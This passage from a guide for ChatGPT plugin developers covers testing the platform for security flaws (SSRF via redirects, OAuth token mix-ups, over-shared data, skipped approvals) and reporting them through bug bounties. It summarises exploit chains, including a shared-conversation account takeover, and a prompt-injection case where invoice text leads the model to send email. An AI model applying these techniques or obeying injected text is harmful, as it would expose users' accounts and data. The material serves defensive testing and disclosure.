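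A developer can't safely repeat Krut's test in full, because a request to a real internal address might return real credentials. In the staging tests of `fetch_attachment`, the tester placed a marker server inside the developer's own network, but nobody outside OpenAI can place one inside OpenAI's network. A safer test uses two public hosts that the developer owns. The first, the plugin's declared server, redirects one request to the second, which appears nowhere in the configuration.

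If the second host logs a request from the platform, the platform follows redirects to undeclared addresses. This is only a candidate finding, because the platform might still block private addresses. If the request also carries the plugin's access token, the platform has sent a user's credential to a host the user never approved. The developer has then confirmed a more serious flaw without redirecting the platform to an internal address.

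The login needs the same test, because the platform also opens the address that the developer's server supplies in its 401 reply.

### Login callbacks and plugin identities

The tester can also use the login service's log to check the platform's part of OAuth. The installation flaw that Salt Labs found in 2023 depended on a state value that an attacker could guess, so the tester can collect the state values from twenty test logins and look for repeats or an obvious pattern, such as a counter. This check can't prove that the values are random.

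To check for mixed-up credentials, the tester connects one ChatGPT account to company A and another to company B, using separate browsers. Both accounts then run several searches at the same time. Each anonymised user identifier in `_meta` should always arrive with a token for the same company. Afterwards, the tester disconnects the plugin from A's account and asks for another invoice. If a call still arrives with A's token, the platform has kept using a credential that the user withdrew.

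A platform can also confuse one plugin's identity with another's. In *Plugin duplication issue leading to permanent plugin submission lockdown*, a developer of one of the original ChatGPT plugins describes changing the address that the plugin's manifest redirected to. According to the developer, OpenAI documented that the final address determined the plugin's domain, but ChatGPT kept the original domain in its records and gave the plugin a new ID after each change. ChatGPT then had two plugins with the same domain, and the developer could no longer install the plugin for testing or submit it for review.

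This fault apparently locked out only the developer who triggered it, since creating a duplicate required control of the domain. It was therefore closer to a reliability problem than a security flaw. But a developer who sees such a mismatch should also check which server receives the login tokens, because mixing up domains at that step could do much more harm.

### More data than the task needs

To test whether a plugin receives too much of the conversation, the tester mentions an invented detail early on, such as an appointment at a clinic called Marker House. The tester then asks for the Harbour Café's unpaid invoice. `search_invoices` needs only the café's name, so "Marker House" should not appear in the raw request.

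Where the phrase appears helps to explain its source. If it is in an argument, the model put it there, and the tester should repeat the conversation many times to measure how often this happens. If it is in `_meta` or a header, the platform's ordinary code probably added it, so it may well appear every time. The tester should also ask for the invoice in a new conversation to see whether ChatGPT's memory supplies the phrase.

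The developer's own schema may have caused the model to send the extra data. OpenAI allows a tool to request a brief statement of the user's intent if this improves the result, but forbids fields that collect the whole conversation. A model that fills a field called `background` with details about a clinic is using the field roughly as the schema defines it. The tester should remove the field and repeat the test before attributing the extra data to the platform.

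Location data is harder to judge. OpenAI describes the location it shares with plugins as coarse, but the sample call in the forum post contains a latitude and longitude with nine or ten decimal places. The poster evidently changed the values, since the coordinates are in Canada but the country is given as the United States. Long decimals also don't prove that a location is precise, because the coordinates of a city's centre can have just as many. A developer can call the plugin from several places and compare the coordinates it receives with the test device's real position. If the coordinates track the device from street to street, they are more precise than OpenAI's description suggests.

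Data about other plugins can leak too. In the 2023 forum thread *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Plugins*, a developer describes a plugin that saved conversations. When asked to save an empty conversation, it sometimes received the tool definitions of other enabled plugins. The developer did not consider this much of a security issue and never pursued it. Those definitions were mostly public, but a list of a user's plugins can reveal which bank or health service the user uses. A tester can check for this leak today by installing a second plugin with an invented name and searching for that name in the requests sent to the first plugin.

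Links are a less obvious way for data to reach the developer. According to OpenAI's changelog, ChatGPT can append a `redirectUrl` value to outside links that a component opens, and developers can switch this off. The tester should click such a link and inspect the full URL that the developer's website receives.

### Missing confirmations and unenforced limits

A user who declines an action assumes that the platform sent nothing. A tester can confirm this only by checking the server's log. The tester sets the account to require approval for every action, asks ChatGPT to email an invoice, leaves the approval request open for a minute and then declines it. The server should never receive a `send_invoice` call. If one arrives while the approval request is still open, the platform has sent it without waiting for the user's decision, although the user would see nothing unusual.

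When a call arrives without an approval request, the tester should first confirm that the platform's live definition labels `send_invoice` as a write action and that the account's settings require approval for it. Otherwise, a wrong label or a permissive setting may explain the missing approval request. In the 2023 case where ChatGPT created a GitHub issue unprompted, commenters noticed that a plugin for reading web pages was also switched on, according to Embrace The Red. Text on a page, the model's own error, or both could have caused the call, and GitHub would have received the same valid call in each case.

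According to OpenAI's developer reference, when a call needs approval, ChatGPT also keeps the call's arguments out of the plugin component's values until the user approves it. A developer can test this with a staging component that sends the contents of `window.openai.toolInput` to their server as soon as it loads. If the recipient's address arrives while the approval request is still open, ChatGPT has not withheld the arguments.

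Clipboard access is also easy to test. OpenAI says components cannot access the clipboard, so the tester copies an invented phrase and has a staging component try to read it. Before reporting any such failure, the tester needs to read exactly what the limit covers. For example, OpenAI restricts the domains that a component can contact, but those restrictions do not apply to requests made inside a page that the component embeds. A tester who missed this exception would mistake such a request for a broken limit.

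One blocked attempt is weak evidence that a limit works. OpenAI described ChatGPT's Python environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests, and an ordinary attempt to reach the internet from it failed, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* describes a way to get data out. Running Python in ChatGPT doesn't require a plugin, so this is not a flaw that a plugin developer can see. But developers should likewise test a component's network limits with several kinds of request to a host they own.

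### Two account takeovers that needed no plugin

A flaw that first appears through a plugin may not depend on one. In October 2026, researchers at Parameter found a way to take over a ChatGPT account when its owner opened a shared conversation. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains that the first working version of the attack used a ChatGPT app that the researchers controlled, so a victim would have had to connect or use that app first.

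The attack combined two ordinary features. ChatGPT can display HTML code from a conversation as a working page, called a preview. It runs the preview in a sandboxed frame on a separate web address, so the preview's code can't read the ChatGPT page around it. ChatGPT can also draw interactive graphs, and it loaded a mathematics library called MathLive into the main page to do so.

MathLive listened for messages about its on-screen keyboard and didn't check where they came from. The preview could send a keyboard layout containing the researchers' HTML, then a second message that made MathLive show the keyboard. MathLive inserted the HTML into the main ChatGPT page, where it created a frame without a sandbox. The browser treated that frame as part of `chatgpt.com`.

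ChatGPT's content security policy still blocked scripts written directly into that frame, but it allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube address returned part of the request as JavaScript, even when it rejected the request as invalid. The researchers put their code in that part of the request, and the browser ran it with the victim's ChatGPT login. The code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server.

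The researchers first used their app to send the messages to MathLive. They then found that an HTML preview could do the same, and put both a graph and a preview into one public conversation, so that the victim only had to open the link. They reproduced this three times in a separate account. OpenAI gave the report P1 priority and fixed the flaw on 26 October. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, reports a $5,000 bounty and calls it "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

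Exploiting the flaw Krut found required control of an Action's address and headers, whereas anyone with a ChatGPT account could have built the shared conversation. This difference affects how many people are at risk. If Parameter's researchers had stopped at the first version, OpenAI might reasonably have assumed that only users of a malicious app were exposed. A developer who finds a flaw through a plugin should therefore try to reproduce it without any plugin, using only their own accounts.

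An attacker who takes over an account can also use its plugins. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, July 2026) describes how the researchers combined a flaw in an image library on OpenAI's community forum with a flaw in OpenAI's login system to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. To prove, without reading sensitive data, that they could reach connected services, they used an employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's internal repository. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid $6,500.

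The researchers, who worked for the security company Hacktron, didn't need their own plugin. GitHub received the pull request through an authorised connection. If someone took over the bakery owner's ChatGPT account, the invoice server would likewise receive a valid token and a plausible call, so its log would probably show nothing wrong. Limits on recipients and a second confirmation on the plugin's own website would still restrict what the attacker could do.

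### The plugin rule in OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty

OpenAI recognised early on that plugin developers could find flaws in its platform. At launch in April 2023, its bug bounty programme covered plugins made by OpenAI and plugins that researchers had created themselves, but not those made by other people, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program*.

GBHackers' *OpenAI Launched Bug Bounty Program* reports that the plugin flaws the program listed included SSRF, OAuth errors, credential security problems, and plugin calls to unrelated domains. Krut's finding two years later was an SSRF flaw. The plugin calls to unrelated domains resemble the redirect test with two public hosts.

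The rule made practical sense because researchers could change their own plugin's configuration and read its server logs without touching anyone else's data. Testing another company's plugin would have put that company's server and customers at risk, and OpenAI could not give permission on their behalf. The 2024 version of OpenAI's policy also limited researchers to their own accounts unless OpenAI authorised otherwise.

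By mid-June 2023 the programme had accepted 50 vulnerabilities, with an average payment of about $786, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. OpenAI did not publish details of any of them, so it is unclear how many, if any, were plugin flaws.

### Locating the fault

Suppose the bakery's owner asks ChatGPT for unpaid invoices and sees one that belongs to another company. The platform may have sent the wrong token, but the invoice server may equally have returned a cached reply, or the component may have displayed old data. The developer should reproduce the problem on the staging server with companies A and B, changing one layer at a time:

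1. **Call the server directly.** The tester replays the saved request with A's token, then B's, then A's again. This uses neither the model nor an MCP client.
2. **Use an independent MCP client.** MCP Inspector shows the raw reply to each call, as Stainless' *MCP Inspector* explains. The tester goes through the full login as each company.
3. **Connect a minimal plugin to ChatGPT.** It needs only the login and one simple tool, with no cache, component or upstream service. The tester should run it on a different host, because a proxy in front of the original server could also mix up replies.
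4. **Repeat the original test from a second ChatGPT account.** The tester should own this account too, and switch off memory and all other plugins.

The minimal plugin's only tool could look like this:

```python
@server.tool(description="Return the name of the connected test company")
def test_company() -> str:
    return verified_token().company
```

If A's ChatGPT account receives "Company B" from this tool, the invoice database can't be the cause. The tester can then connect OpenAI's API Playground to the MCP server and inspect the raw requests and responses. If the fault appears in ChatGPT but not in the Playground, ChatGPT's interface or settings are the more likely cause. After any change to the plugin, the tester should refresh its definitions and start a new conversation so old data doesn't affect the result.

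| Direct call | Independent client | Minimal plugin in ChatGPT | Full plugin from a second account | Most likely location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Fault | Correct | Fault | The server's code or the upstream service |
| Correct | Fault | Correct | Fault | The server's MCP or login code |
| Correct | Fault | Correct | Correct | The independent client, or the first ChatGPT account |
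| Correct | Correct | Correct | Fault | A part that the minimal plugin lacks, such as the component |
| Correct | Correct | Fault | Fault | The platform |
| Correct | Correct | Fault | Correct | The first account's settings, stored login or cached definitions |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Unknown, perhaps an intermittent fault |

In the fourth row, the developer adds the missing parts to the minimal plugin one at a time until the fault returns. The fifth row is the strongest evidence that the platform is at fault, but the two plugins may still share a faulty login service or MCP library. Yang and colleagues found gaps in the official libraries, which is a good reason to repeat the test with a library in another language.

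A single "Correct" result is weak evidence if the fault is intermittent. As in the marker test, each column needs about 60 clean calls to make a 5% failure rate unlikely.

Testing for a missing confirmation requires a different procedure, because neither a direct call nor MCP Inspector goes through ChatGPT's approval step. The tester can start with the minimal plugin and a harmless write tool, such as one that adds a line to a test file. The direct call then only confirms that the tool works.

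Comparing two platforms can replace some of these steps. In the forum post *Bug Report*, a developer describes a server that put an identifier in the hidden `_meta` part of a tool's result. The plugin's component received the identifier in Claude but not in ChatGPT. Since the server was the same, its code was unlikely to be the cause. A reply in another thread, *ChatGPT MCP Apps bridge drops custom _meta from tool results in ui/notifications/tool-result*, said the reports were being tracked.

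This showed that the difference was in ChatGPT, but not that it was a flaw. OpenAI's reference lists a separate value, `window.openai.toolResponseMetadata`, that contains the hidden `_meta`, so ChatGPT may provide the data elsewhere. The missing identifier was a compatibility problem. Giving the identifier to another plugin's component would have been a security flaw.

### What the developer cannot see

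The developer can't see the model's full context, so an unrelated address in a `send_invoice` call is hard to trace. It could have come from the user, the model's memory, an earlier document or another plugin. In a test conversation, the tester controls most of this text and can remove it piece by piece to find the source, which isn't possible with a real customer's conversation.

Developers can't see into other plugins either. A developer who finds that the platform sends tokens to the wrong host can't tell whether this affects every plugin or only those with a particular login setting. Repeating the test on someone else's plugin would break a rule like the one OpenAI set in 2023. The developer can narrow the possibilities by testing a second plugin of their own with different settings, but only the platform operator can count the plugins and users affected.

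Developers don't have access to the platform's logs, which could settle many of these cases. In *Feature Request*, a developer describes trying to connect an MCP server to OpenAI's App Builder and getting only a one-line message about an unhandled error. Every response from the server had the status 200 OK, so the developer concluded that the failure was inside App Builder. That may be right, but a response with status 200 can still contain something that App Builder can't read. The developer asked OpenAI for a debugging mode that would show which step had failed.

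Anyone can become a plugin developer. OpenAI offers Developer Mode to Plus and Pro subscribers as well as business and education accounts, and a test server can run on a cheap hosting plan. Developers are therefore not a trusted group, and an operator shouldn't lower a flaw's rating merely because the attacker needs a plugin. Whether the victim must install that plugin matters more, and Krut's flaw shows that sometimes the victim doesn't have to install anything.

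OpenAI can examine these connections from its own side and give outside testers access that ordinary developers lack. On 6 November 2026, it announced work with Hacktron to assess the security of its systems when they interact with third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). This work is separate from the security sprint OpenAI announced on 2 November with Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to test its defences.

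Hacktron's July attack had already shown how much an attacker could reach through an employee's connected services. But EconoTimes doesn't say which connections the new work covers or whether Hacktron will test outside plugin developers' servers, so its article gives the invoice plugin's developer no reason to skip any of these tests.

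## Reporting a flaw to the platform operator

Before writing a report, the developer should work out who can change the faulty part, because the wrong organisation may simply close the report. If the fault-location tests show that ChatGPT sent company A's token with company B's call, only OpenAI can repair the fault. For other results, the report should go to someone else.

### Who can repair the flaw

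| What the tests show | Who can repair it | Where to report it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A direct call to the server reproduces the flaw, and the developer's own code causes it | The plugin developer | The developer's own tracker, with a notice to OpenAI |
| A small program that contains little except the MCP library reproduces it | The library's maintainers | Their private reporting form or security address |
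| Two unrelated libraries have the flaw, and both follow the specification correctly | The maintainers of the protocol | The MCP project's private security contact |
| The accounting service returns B's invoice in response to A's own token | The upstream service | The service's security contact |
| Only calls from ChatGPT show the fault, even with a minimal plugin | The platform operator | OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty |
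| An invoice comment leads the model to call `send_invoice` | The platform operator and the plugin developer | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, and the developer's own tracker |
| The model gives a bad answer that affects no data or account | The platform operator | OpenAI's form for model behaviour |

OpenAI's developer terms require developers to report flaws even in their own code. Developers must promptly contact OpenAI with the details of any vulnerability or breach they discover that relates to their API or to a request they receive from an app.

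OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes how the company reports flaws in other people's software, and is a useful model for reports about libraries and upstream services. OpenAI generally follows the recipient's procedure, prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting, and avoids public issue trackers. If the recipient doesn't respond, OpenAI may turn to a CERT, a public or private team that coordinates responses to security problems.

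Some flaws need work from two organisations. If ChatGPT sends the wrong token, OpenAI has to fix the cause, but the invoice server can limit the damage in the meantime. It can record which anonymised user identifier arrives with each token and refuse a call if the token later arrives with a different one. Because the identifier is sometimes missing, the server can use a mismatch to refuse a call but must never treat the identifier as proof of who is calling. The developer should save the evidence before adding this check, and leave the check off the staging server, where it would hide the flaw from later tests.

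When a library or the accounting service is also at fault, each organisation should get a report about its own part, as Salt Labs did in 2023 with OpenAI, PluginLab and Kesem AI. OpenAI (2025) asks reporters not to share a flaw's details while it works on a fix, so a developer who also has to inform the accounting service should say so in the first report to OpenAI and ask what they may pass on. They should also ask both organisations which repair has to go first. If the accounting service began to reject the old kind of token before the plugin could obtain the new kind, every customer would lose access.

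Plugin developers also receive reports. Anthropic's directory terms require them to maintain a way for Anthropic and third parties to report vulnerabilities. Developers must also investigate those reports with reasonable care. A monitored address such as `security@example.com` would be enough for a small company.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI takes most reports through two programmes on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others. OpenAI's `security.txt`, a file that lists a company's security contacts, also gives the address `disclosure@openai.com` and a key for encrypting messages. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days.

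The Security Bug Bounty is for conventional technical flaws. Krut used it to report the SSRF flaw in Actions, according to SecurityWeek. The mixed-up token belongs there too, because OpenAI (2026) directs reports of any flaw that lets users reach data or functions beyond their permissions to that program.

OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards in November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for report quality and for researchers with a record of earlier findings. The $100,000 maximum already existed, so the higher total comes from the bonuses. The increase in ordinary rewards probably matters more to a plugin developer, since the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium,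 high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

Most researchers earn far less than the maximum. OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by late March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The average payout was about $591 in the three months before OpenAI launched its safety bug bounty, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. OpenAI is also topping up rewards from the 30 days before the November announcement, which could include the $5,000 for Parameter's account takeover if OpenAI awarded it in that period.

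OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harmful flaws that don't meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability. One category is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The programme covers connectors and MCP integrations and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own content rules, are out of scope.

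For prompt injection, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. The marker test on the invoice comment would fall well short if the model proposed the forbidden call in nine of 300 trials. The threshold makes reports easier for OpenAI to check, but it's a poor test of whether a plugin is safe, because an attacker can make many attempts. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials, but twelve successes in 20 would be weak evidence of a rate above 50%, so it makes sense to run at least a hundred.

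A report also needs to propose a specific remedy. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI will not reward "requests for general product improvements". A request to make the model more resistant to prompt injection might well count as one. A better proposal would be that ChatGPT ask for approval whenever an email address in a call comes from a tool's output rather than from the user.

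OpenAI has used a separate feedback form for undesirable model behaviour with no security effect. Under its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI directed reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations (invented output) to that form and did not accept them through Bugcrowd. It has since started paying for reports of some model problems through its Safety Bug Bounty, but a false answer about an invoice's due date still belongs on the form. If a developer submits a report to the wrong one of the two bounty programmes, OpenAI can move it to the other.

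### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic takes reports of technical flaws through its bug bounty on HackerOne. Its older vulnerability disclosure programme stopped accepting submissions in 2026, and Anthropic (2026) now asks for those reports through the bounty or a direct submission form.

Anthropic gives no reward for a report that lacks the detail to reproduce the flaw, though its main rules set no minimum reproduction rate. Each report should cover one vulnerability, unless the researcher has to combine several to show the impact. Researchers must create their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add a header with their HackerOne name to their requests. Plugin developers can't add this header to the calls that Claude sends to their server, so the report should list the test accounts and the times of those calls to let Anthropic find the calls.

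Anthropic has a separate programme for model safety, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Technical flaws such as SQL injection go through the ordinary channel. A prompt injection that causes a tool call has features of both a model safety problem and a technical flaw, and a developer who isn't sure where to report it can ask Anthropic before sending the details.

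Google and Microsoft have both extended their bug bounties to AI and to third-party open-source code that affects their cloud services, according to Quinn. Microsoft's expansion also added products that had no bounty before. That could help a plugin developer who finds a flaw in a library that Copilot depends on. Before testing on either company's platform, the developer should check whether the programme currently accepts attacks that need a plugin and whether it requires a prompt injection to succeed at a minimum rate.

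### Staying within the rules

Legal safe harbour is an operator's promise not to take legal action against researchers for testing that its rules permit, so a tester should read the programme's current page and save a dated copy before starting. OpenAI's disclosure policy refers researchers to its bounty page for detailed rules. HackerOne lists Anthropic's now-closed disclosure programme as covered by the "gold standard" safe harbour, which is HackerOne's standard wording. A tester should check whether the bounty that replaced it has the same protection.

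OpenAI's 2024 rules are no longer current, but later documents repeat several of their requirements. For example, the Safety Bug Bounty still limits researchers to their own accounts. Any victim account must be a test account that the researcher owns, and the test must not put real accounts at risk. The same SecurityWeek article reports that this programme follows the security bounty's rules with some additions.

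OpenAI requires researchers testing MCP risks to comply with the terms of any third party involved. The invoice plugin's developer may therefore need the accounting service's consent before sending it hostile input, even from a test account. A simpler solution is to write a small mock of the service that returns invented invoices. The flaw in this example lies between ChatGPT and the plugin, so using a mock does not affect the result.

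The 2024 rules also explained what to do when a flaw exposes someone else's data: stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. This is still sensible practice. For a plugin developer it involves a few more steps:

1. Stop the test. Don't run it again to see whether more data appears.
2. Write down the time, the conversation, the request identifiers and the kind of data, such as "an invoice with a name and address", but not the data itself.
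3. Send the report. If the data is sensitive, use the encrypted route.
4. Delete screenshots, exported files, and copies in the staging server's logs and backups.

OpenAI may need the ChatGPT conversation to find out where the data came from, so the tester should identify the conversation in the report and ask whether to delete it.

If the exposed data belongs to a developer's own customers, the developer can't just delete the record. Data protection law may require the developer to inform those customers or a regulator, and a bounty's confidentiality rule does not remove that duty.

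The tester should also avoid attaching conditions to a report. OpenAI's 2024 rules denied safe harbour to anyone who used threats or extortion, and its disclosure policy still requires people who report incidents to share the information unconditionally. The tester may ask about a reward but should not withhold the reproduction steps until OpenAI agrees to pay.

### A model report

The following report describes an invented flaw. The developer found it with the minimal plugin, whose only tool returns the name of the connected test company.

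| Field | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Summary | When two ChatGPT accounts use the same plugin at the same moment, ChatGPT sometimes sends one account's access token with the other account's call. |
| Affected component | ChatGPT on the web, connection to MCP plugins that use OAuth. We suspect the step that selects the token. |
| Versions and times | Test plugin 0.3. Simultaneous trials on 1 December 2026, 09:00–11:40 UTC. Control trials the same day, 13:00–17:30 UTC. The model name for each trial is in the attached file. |
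| Minimal reproduction | 1. Connect account 1 to Company A and account 2 to Company B, in separate browsers. 2. In both accounts, ask "Which test company is connected?" within one second. 3. Compare the answers. Please allow at least 42 attempts. |
| Expected behaviour | Account 2's call carries B's token, and account 2 sees "Company B". |
| Observed behaviour | Account 2's call sometimes carries A's token, and account 2 sees "Company A". |
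| Success count | 14 of 200 simultaneous pairs (7%). None of 200 pairs in which the accounts asked one minute apart. |
| Request identifiers | For each of the 14 failures, the attached file gives the time in milliseconds, the request `id`, the `openai/subject` and `openai/session` values, and a hash of the token. |
| Impact | A customer could read another customer's invoices and send emails in that customer's name. The victim only has to be using the plugin. We have not found a way to choose the victim. We used two test companies and saw no real customer's data. |
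| Evidence that the fault lies in the platform | The wrong token is in the raw request, which we save before any plugin code runs. Account 2 sent B's token in the other 186 pairs. Simultaneous direct calls and calls from an independent MCP client returned the correct company in 200 of 200 pairs each. A second plugin, with an MCP library in another language, showed the fault in 5 of 60 pairs. |
| Proposed repair | Before sending a call, check that the token belongs to the account that made the request, and stop the call if it doesn't. We can't see the cause from outside. |
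| Contact | A named engineer, `security@example.com`, an encryption key, and working hours in UTC. |

The summary helps the first reader send the report to the right team. It should describe what happened without guessing at the cause. "ChatGPT breaks OAuth" is too vague because it could refer to many different faults. The component field also helps route the report, and it separates what the developer observed from what they suspect.

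Times and request identifiers let OpenAI's engineers find the same calls in their own logs. With those logs, they might confirm the fault without reproducing it. The times should be in UTC, because a one-hour error could lead an engineer to the wrong calls. The versions help show whether the fault began with a particular release.

A minimal reproduction includes only what is needed to trigger the flaw. If the tester used the full invoice plugin, someone at OpenAI would first have to check whether its database, cache or visual component caused the problem. Stating the expected behaviour beside the observed behaviour prevents an argument about whether the result is intended.

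The success count helps keep the operator from dismissing the report too soon. At a rate of 7%, a person who tries ten times has a 48% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. By the formula from the marker test, forty-two attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. The control trials are just as useful because they suggest that the flaw depends on timing, which helps an engineer decide where to look.

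The impact field should describe what an attacker could do and what the developer didn't test. A report loses credibility as soon as someone checks an exaggerated claim. In this case the victim doesn't have to install anything malicious or click a link, which probably raises the severity, but the attacker can't choose a victim, which lowers it.

Someone who doubts the report will first check the evidence that the platform is at fault. The developer needs to rule out the harmless explanation that the tester was still logged in as Company A when connecting account 2. The other 186 calls rule this out because account 2 sent Company B's token in them, which it could not have done if the tester had connected it to Company A.

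Proposing a fix can save time even if OpenAI chooses a different one. It also shows that the problem has a definite fix, which the Safety Bug Bounty requires. The contact should be someone who can answer technical questions and run another test the same day OpenAI asks for one.

Before sending the report, the developer should remove every working access token, login code and client secret, and the password of any account with real data. Token hashes can stay, because nobody can recover a long random token from its hash. The developer should also remove the location from the `_meta` block and crop the titles of other conversations out of screenshots. The test account identifiers should stay, since OpenAI can't find the calls without them. After sending the report, the developer can revoke the test tokens unless OpenAI asks for more trials.

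Under OpenAI's policy for its outgoing reports, a security engineer other than the finder reviews each one for accuracy and reproducibility. A small company can get much of the same benefit by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the flaw to reproduce it using only the steps in the draft.

### Telling leaked data from invented output

The mixed-up token leaves a clear trace in the developer's log, but a report is much harder to judge if the only evidence is text the model wrote. In the Bugcrowd disclosure *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like another person's medical records during ordinary use of ChatGPT.

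According to Uzonyi, a reviewer closed the first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. A follow-up was marked as a duplicate. After a third report, the first was reopened with a message that a broader internal review had validated the technical issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, rated it P1, Bugcrowd's highest priority, and paid $2,000.

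The disclosure contradicts itself on whether OpenAI confirmed that the data was real and belonged to another user. The abstract states that it did, but a later passage states that OpenAI did not confirm this or even that the text contained personal information. OpenAI acknowledged only unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to the conversation. The rating and the payment are good evidence of a serious fault, but they don't show that these records were real, because a fault could be capable of exposing data without having done so in this conversation.

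Uzonyi offers two possible causes. ChatGPT may have reused stored computation from another user's request, or a search of uploaded files may have failed to exclude files from other accounts. Uzonyi did not run controlled tests to tell these apart and had no access to OpenAI's systems. Real data could also appear if the model reproduced a document from its training data, which would be a privacy problem but not a leak between accounts.

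OpenAI could have settled the matter with two checks. First, it could have examined the complete input that the model received for that request. If the input included another user's file, the records leaked. Finding no such file would not quite rule out a leak, since reused computation might not appear in the logged text. Second, OpenAI could have searched stored files and conversations for exact phrases from the output. A long match with a file that another user uploaded earlier would be very hard to explain as invention. If neither check found anything, the model more likely invented the records or drew them from its training data.

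Uzonyi thinks OpenAI ran such a comparison but describes that as an inference. The disclosure recommends that operators always run one before closing such a report, and that they treat detailed, consistent personal data as a reason to investigate. The first recommendation is sound, provided that staff can run an automated search without reading strangers' files. The second is weaker because language models can produce a convincing patient record with a name, dates and diagnostic codes, so detail is little evidence that the patient exists.

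An outsider can't safely run either check. Looking up the person named in the output would mean investigating a stranger's medical history, and a common name would probably match someone anyway. The outsider can instead upload a file containing a random string of 16 hexadecimal characters to one account, then watch for the string in another. There are about 18 billion billion such strings, so a model would essentially never invent the right one. If the string never appears, that is only weak evidence against a fault that occurs in narrow conditions.

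The invoice plugin's developer is in a better position because they hold the original records. Suppose ChatGPT shows the bakery an unfamiliar invoice, number 2002 for £418.37. The developer first checks whether the server's reply contained it. If it didn't, the developer looks up invoice 2002 in the accounting data. A matching number is weak evidence because invoice numbers run in sequence and a model could guess one. A matching amount is stronger evidence because, if amounts were spread evenly up to £1,000, a guess would match to the penny about once in 100,000 attempts. If the customer's name and the date matched too, a coincidence would be very unlikely. If no such invoice exists, the model probably made it up, as ChatGPT did in 2023 when it attributed the same shoes to two different shops.

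The first person to read the report usually has none of this information and also has to deal with a growing number of poor reports. GitHub split its bounty into public and private programmes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A reviewer who sees many invented leaks will tend to assume that the next one is invented too. Outsiders can't easily check how often that assumption is wrong, because operators don't always publish what they fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid bounties for such flaws and then kept quiet about them.

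A closed report may not have reached the operator. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a flaw in OpenAI's log viewer that could leak data from applications built on its API. PromptArmor followed up on its report four times, but it was still closed as "Not applicable". OpenAI had not seen the original report because Bugcrowd handled the first review. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published an article about it.

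A developer whose report is closed should reply with new evidence, since repeating the original argument is unlikely to help. For the mixed-up token, that could be new trials with request identifiers from the same day. If the reviewer still can't reproduce the fault, the developer can write to `disclosure@openai.com`, give the Bugcrowd report number, and ask an OpenAI engineer to look up one failed call by its time and identifiers.

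## Repair, retesting and public disclosure

If an OpenAI engineer finds the failed call in the company's logs, the developer and OpenAI can stop debating the evidence and work on fixing the token mix-up. This can take a while, because an acknowledgement only confirms that the report arrived. The developer should ask OpenAI to confirm when it has reproduced the fault, and offer new request identifiers if the old ones no longer match anything in the logs.

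The operator then rates the flaw, and the rating largely determines how soon someone works on it. Bugcrowd has its own priority scale, but most public records use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts a few judgements about an attack into a score from 0 to 10. For the mixed-up token, most of these judgements follow from the impact stated in the report.

Only the attack complexity metric is in doubt. A reviewer might rate complexity as high because the attacker can't control which call fails, and the flaw then scores 6.8 (medium) under CVSS version 3.1. If the reviewer rates complexity as low because anyone can repeat the request as often as they like, the same flaw scores 8.1 (high). A developer who disagrees with a rating should therefore challenge the specific judgement behind it.

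### Containing the damage before the repair

Containment limits the harm while the repair is unfinished. The operator and the developer can each do part of it:

| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | What it can leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disable the plugin | Operator | All calls from the platform to the plugin | Direct calls to the developer's server |
| Narrow its network access | Operator | Requests to blocked hosts | Leaks through hosts that remain permitted |
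| Remove it from the directory | Operator | New installations | Existing connections, unless the operator also disables the plugin |
| Revoke tokens | Developer | Use of stolen tokens | New tokens, if the login itself is at fault |
| Switch off one tool | Developer | Calls to that tool from any source | Other tools that reach the same data |

OpenAI could contain the token mix-up by handling simultaneous calls to the same plugin one at a time, since no errors occurred in the trials when the accounts sent requests a minute apart. Revoking tokens would not help, because ChatGPT would mix up the new ones in the same way. For an SSRF flaw like Krut's, the operator can block requests to the cloud metadata address while engineers repair the redirect handling.

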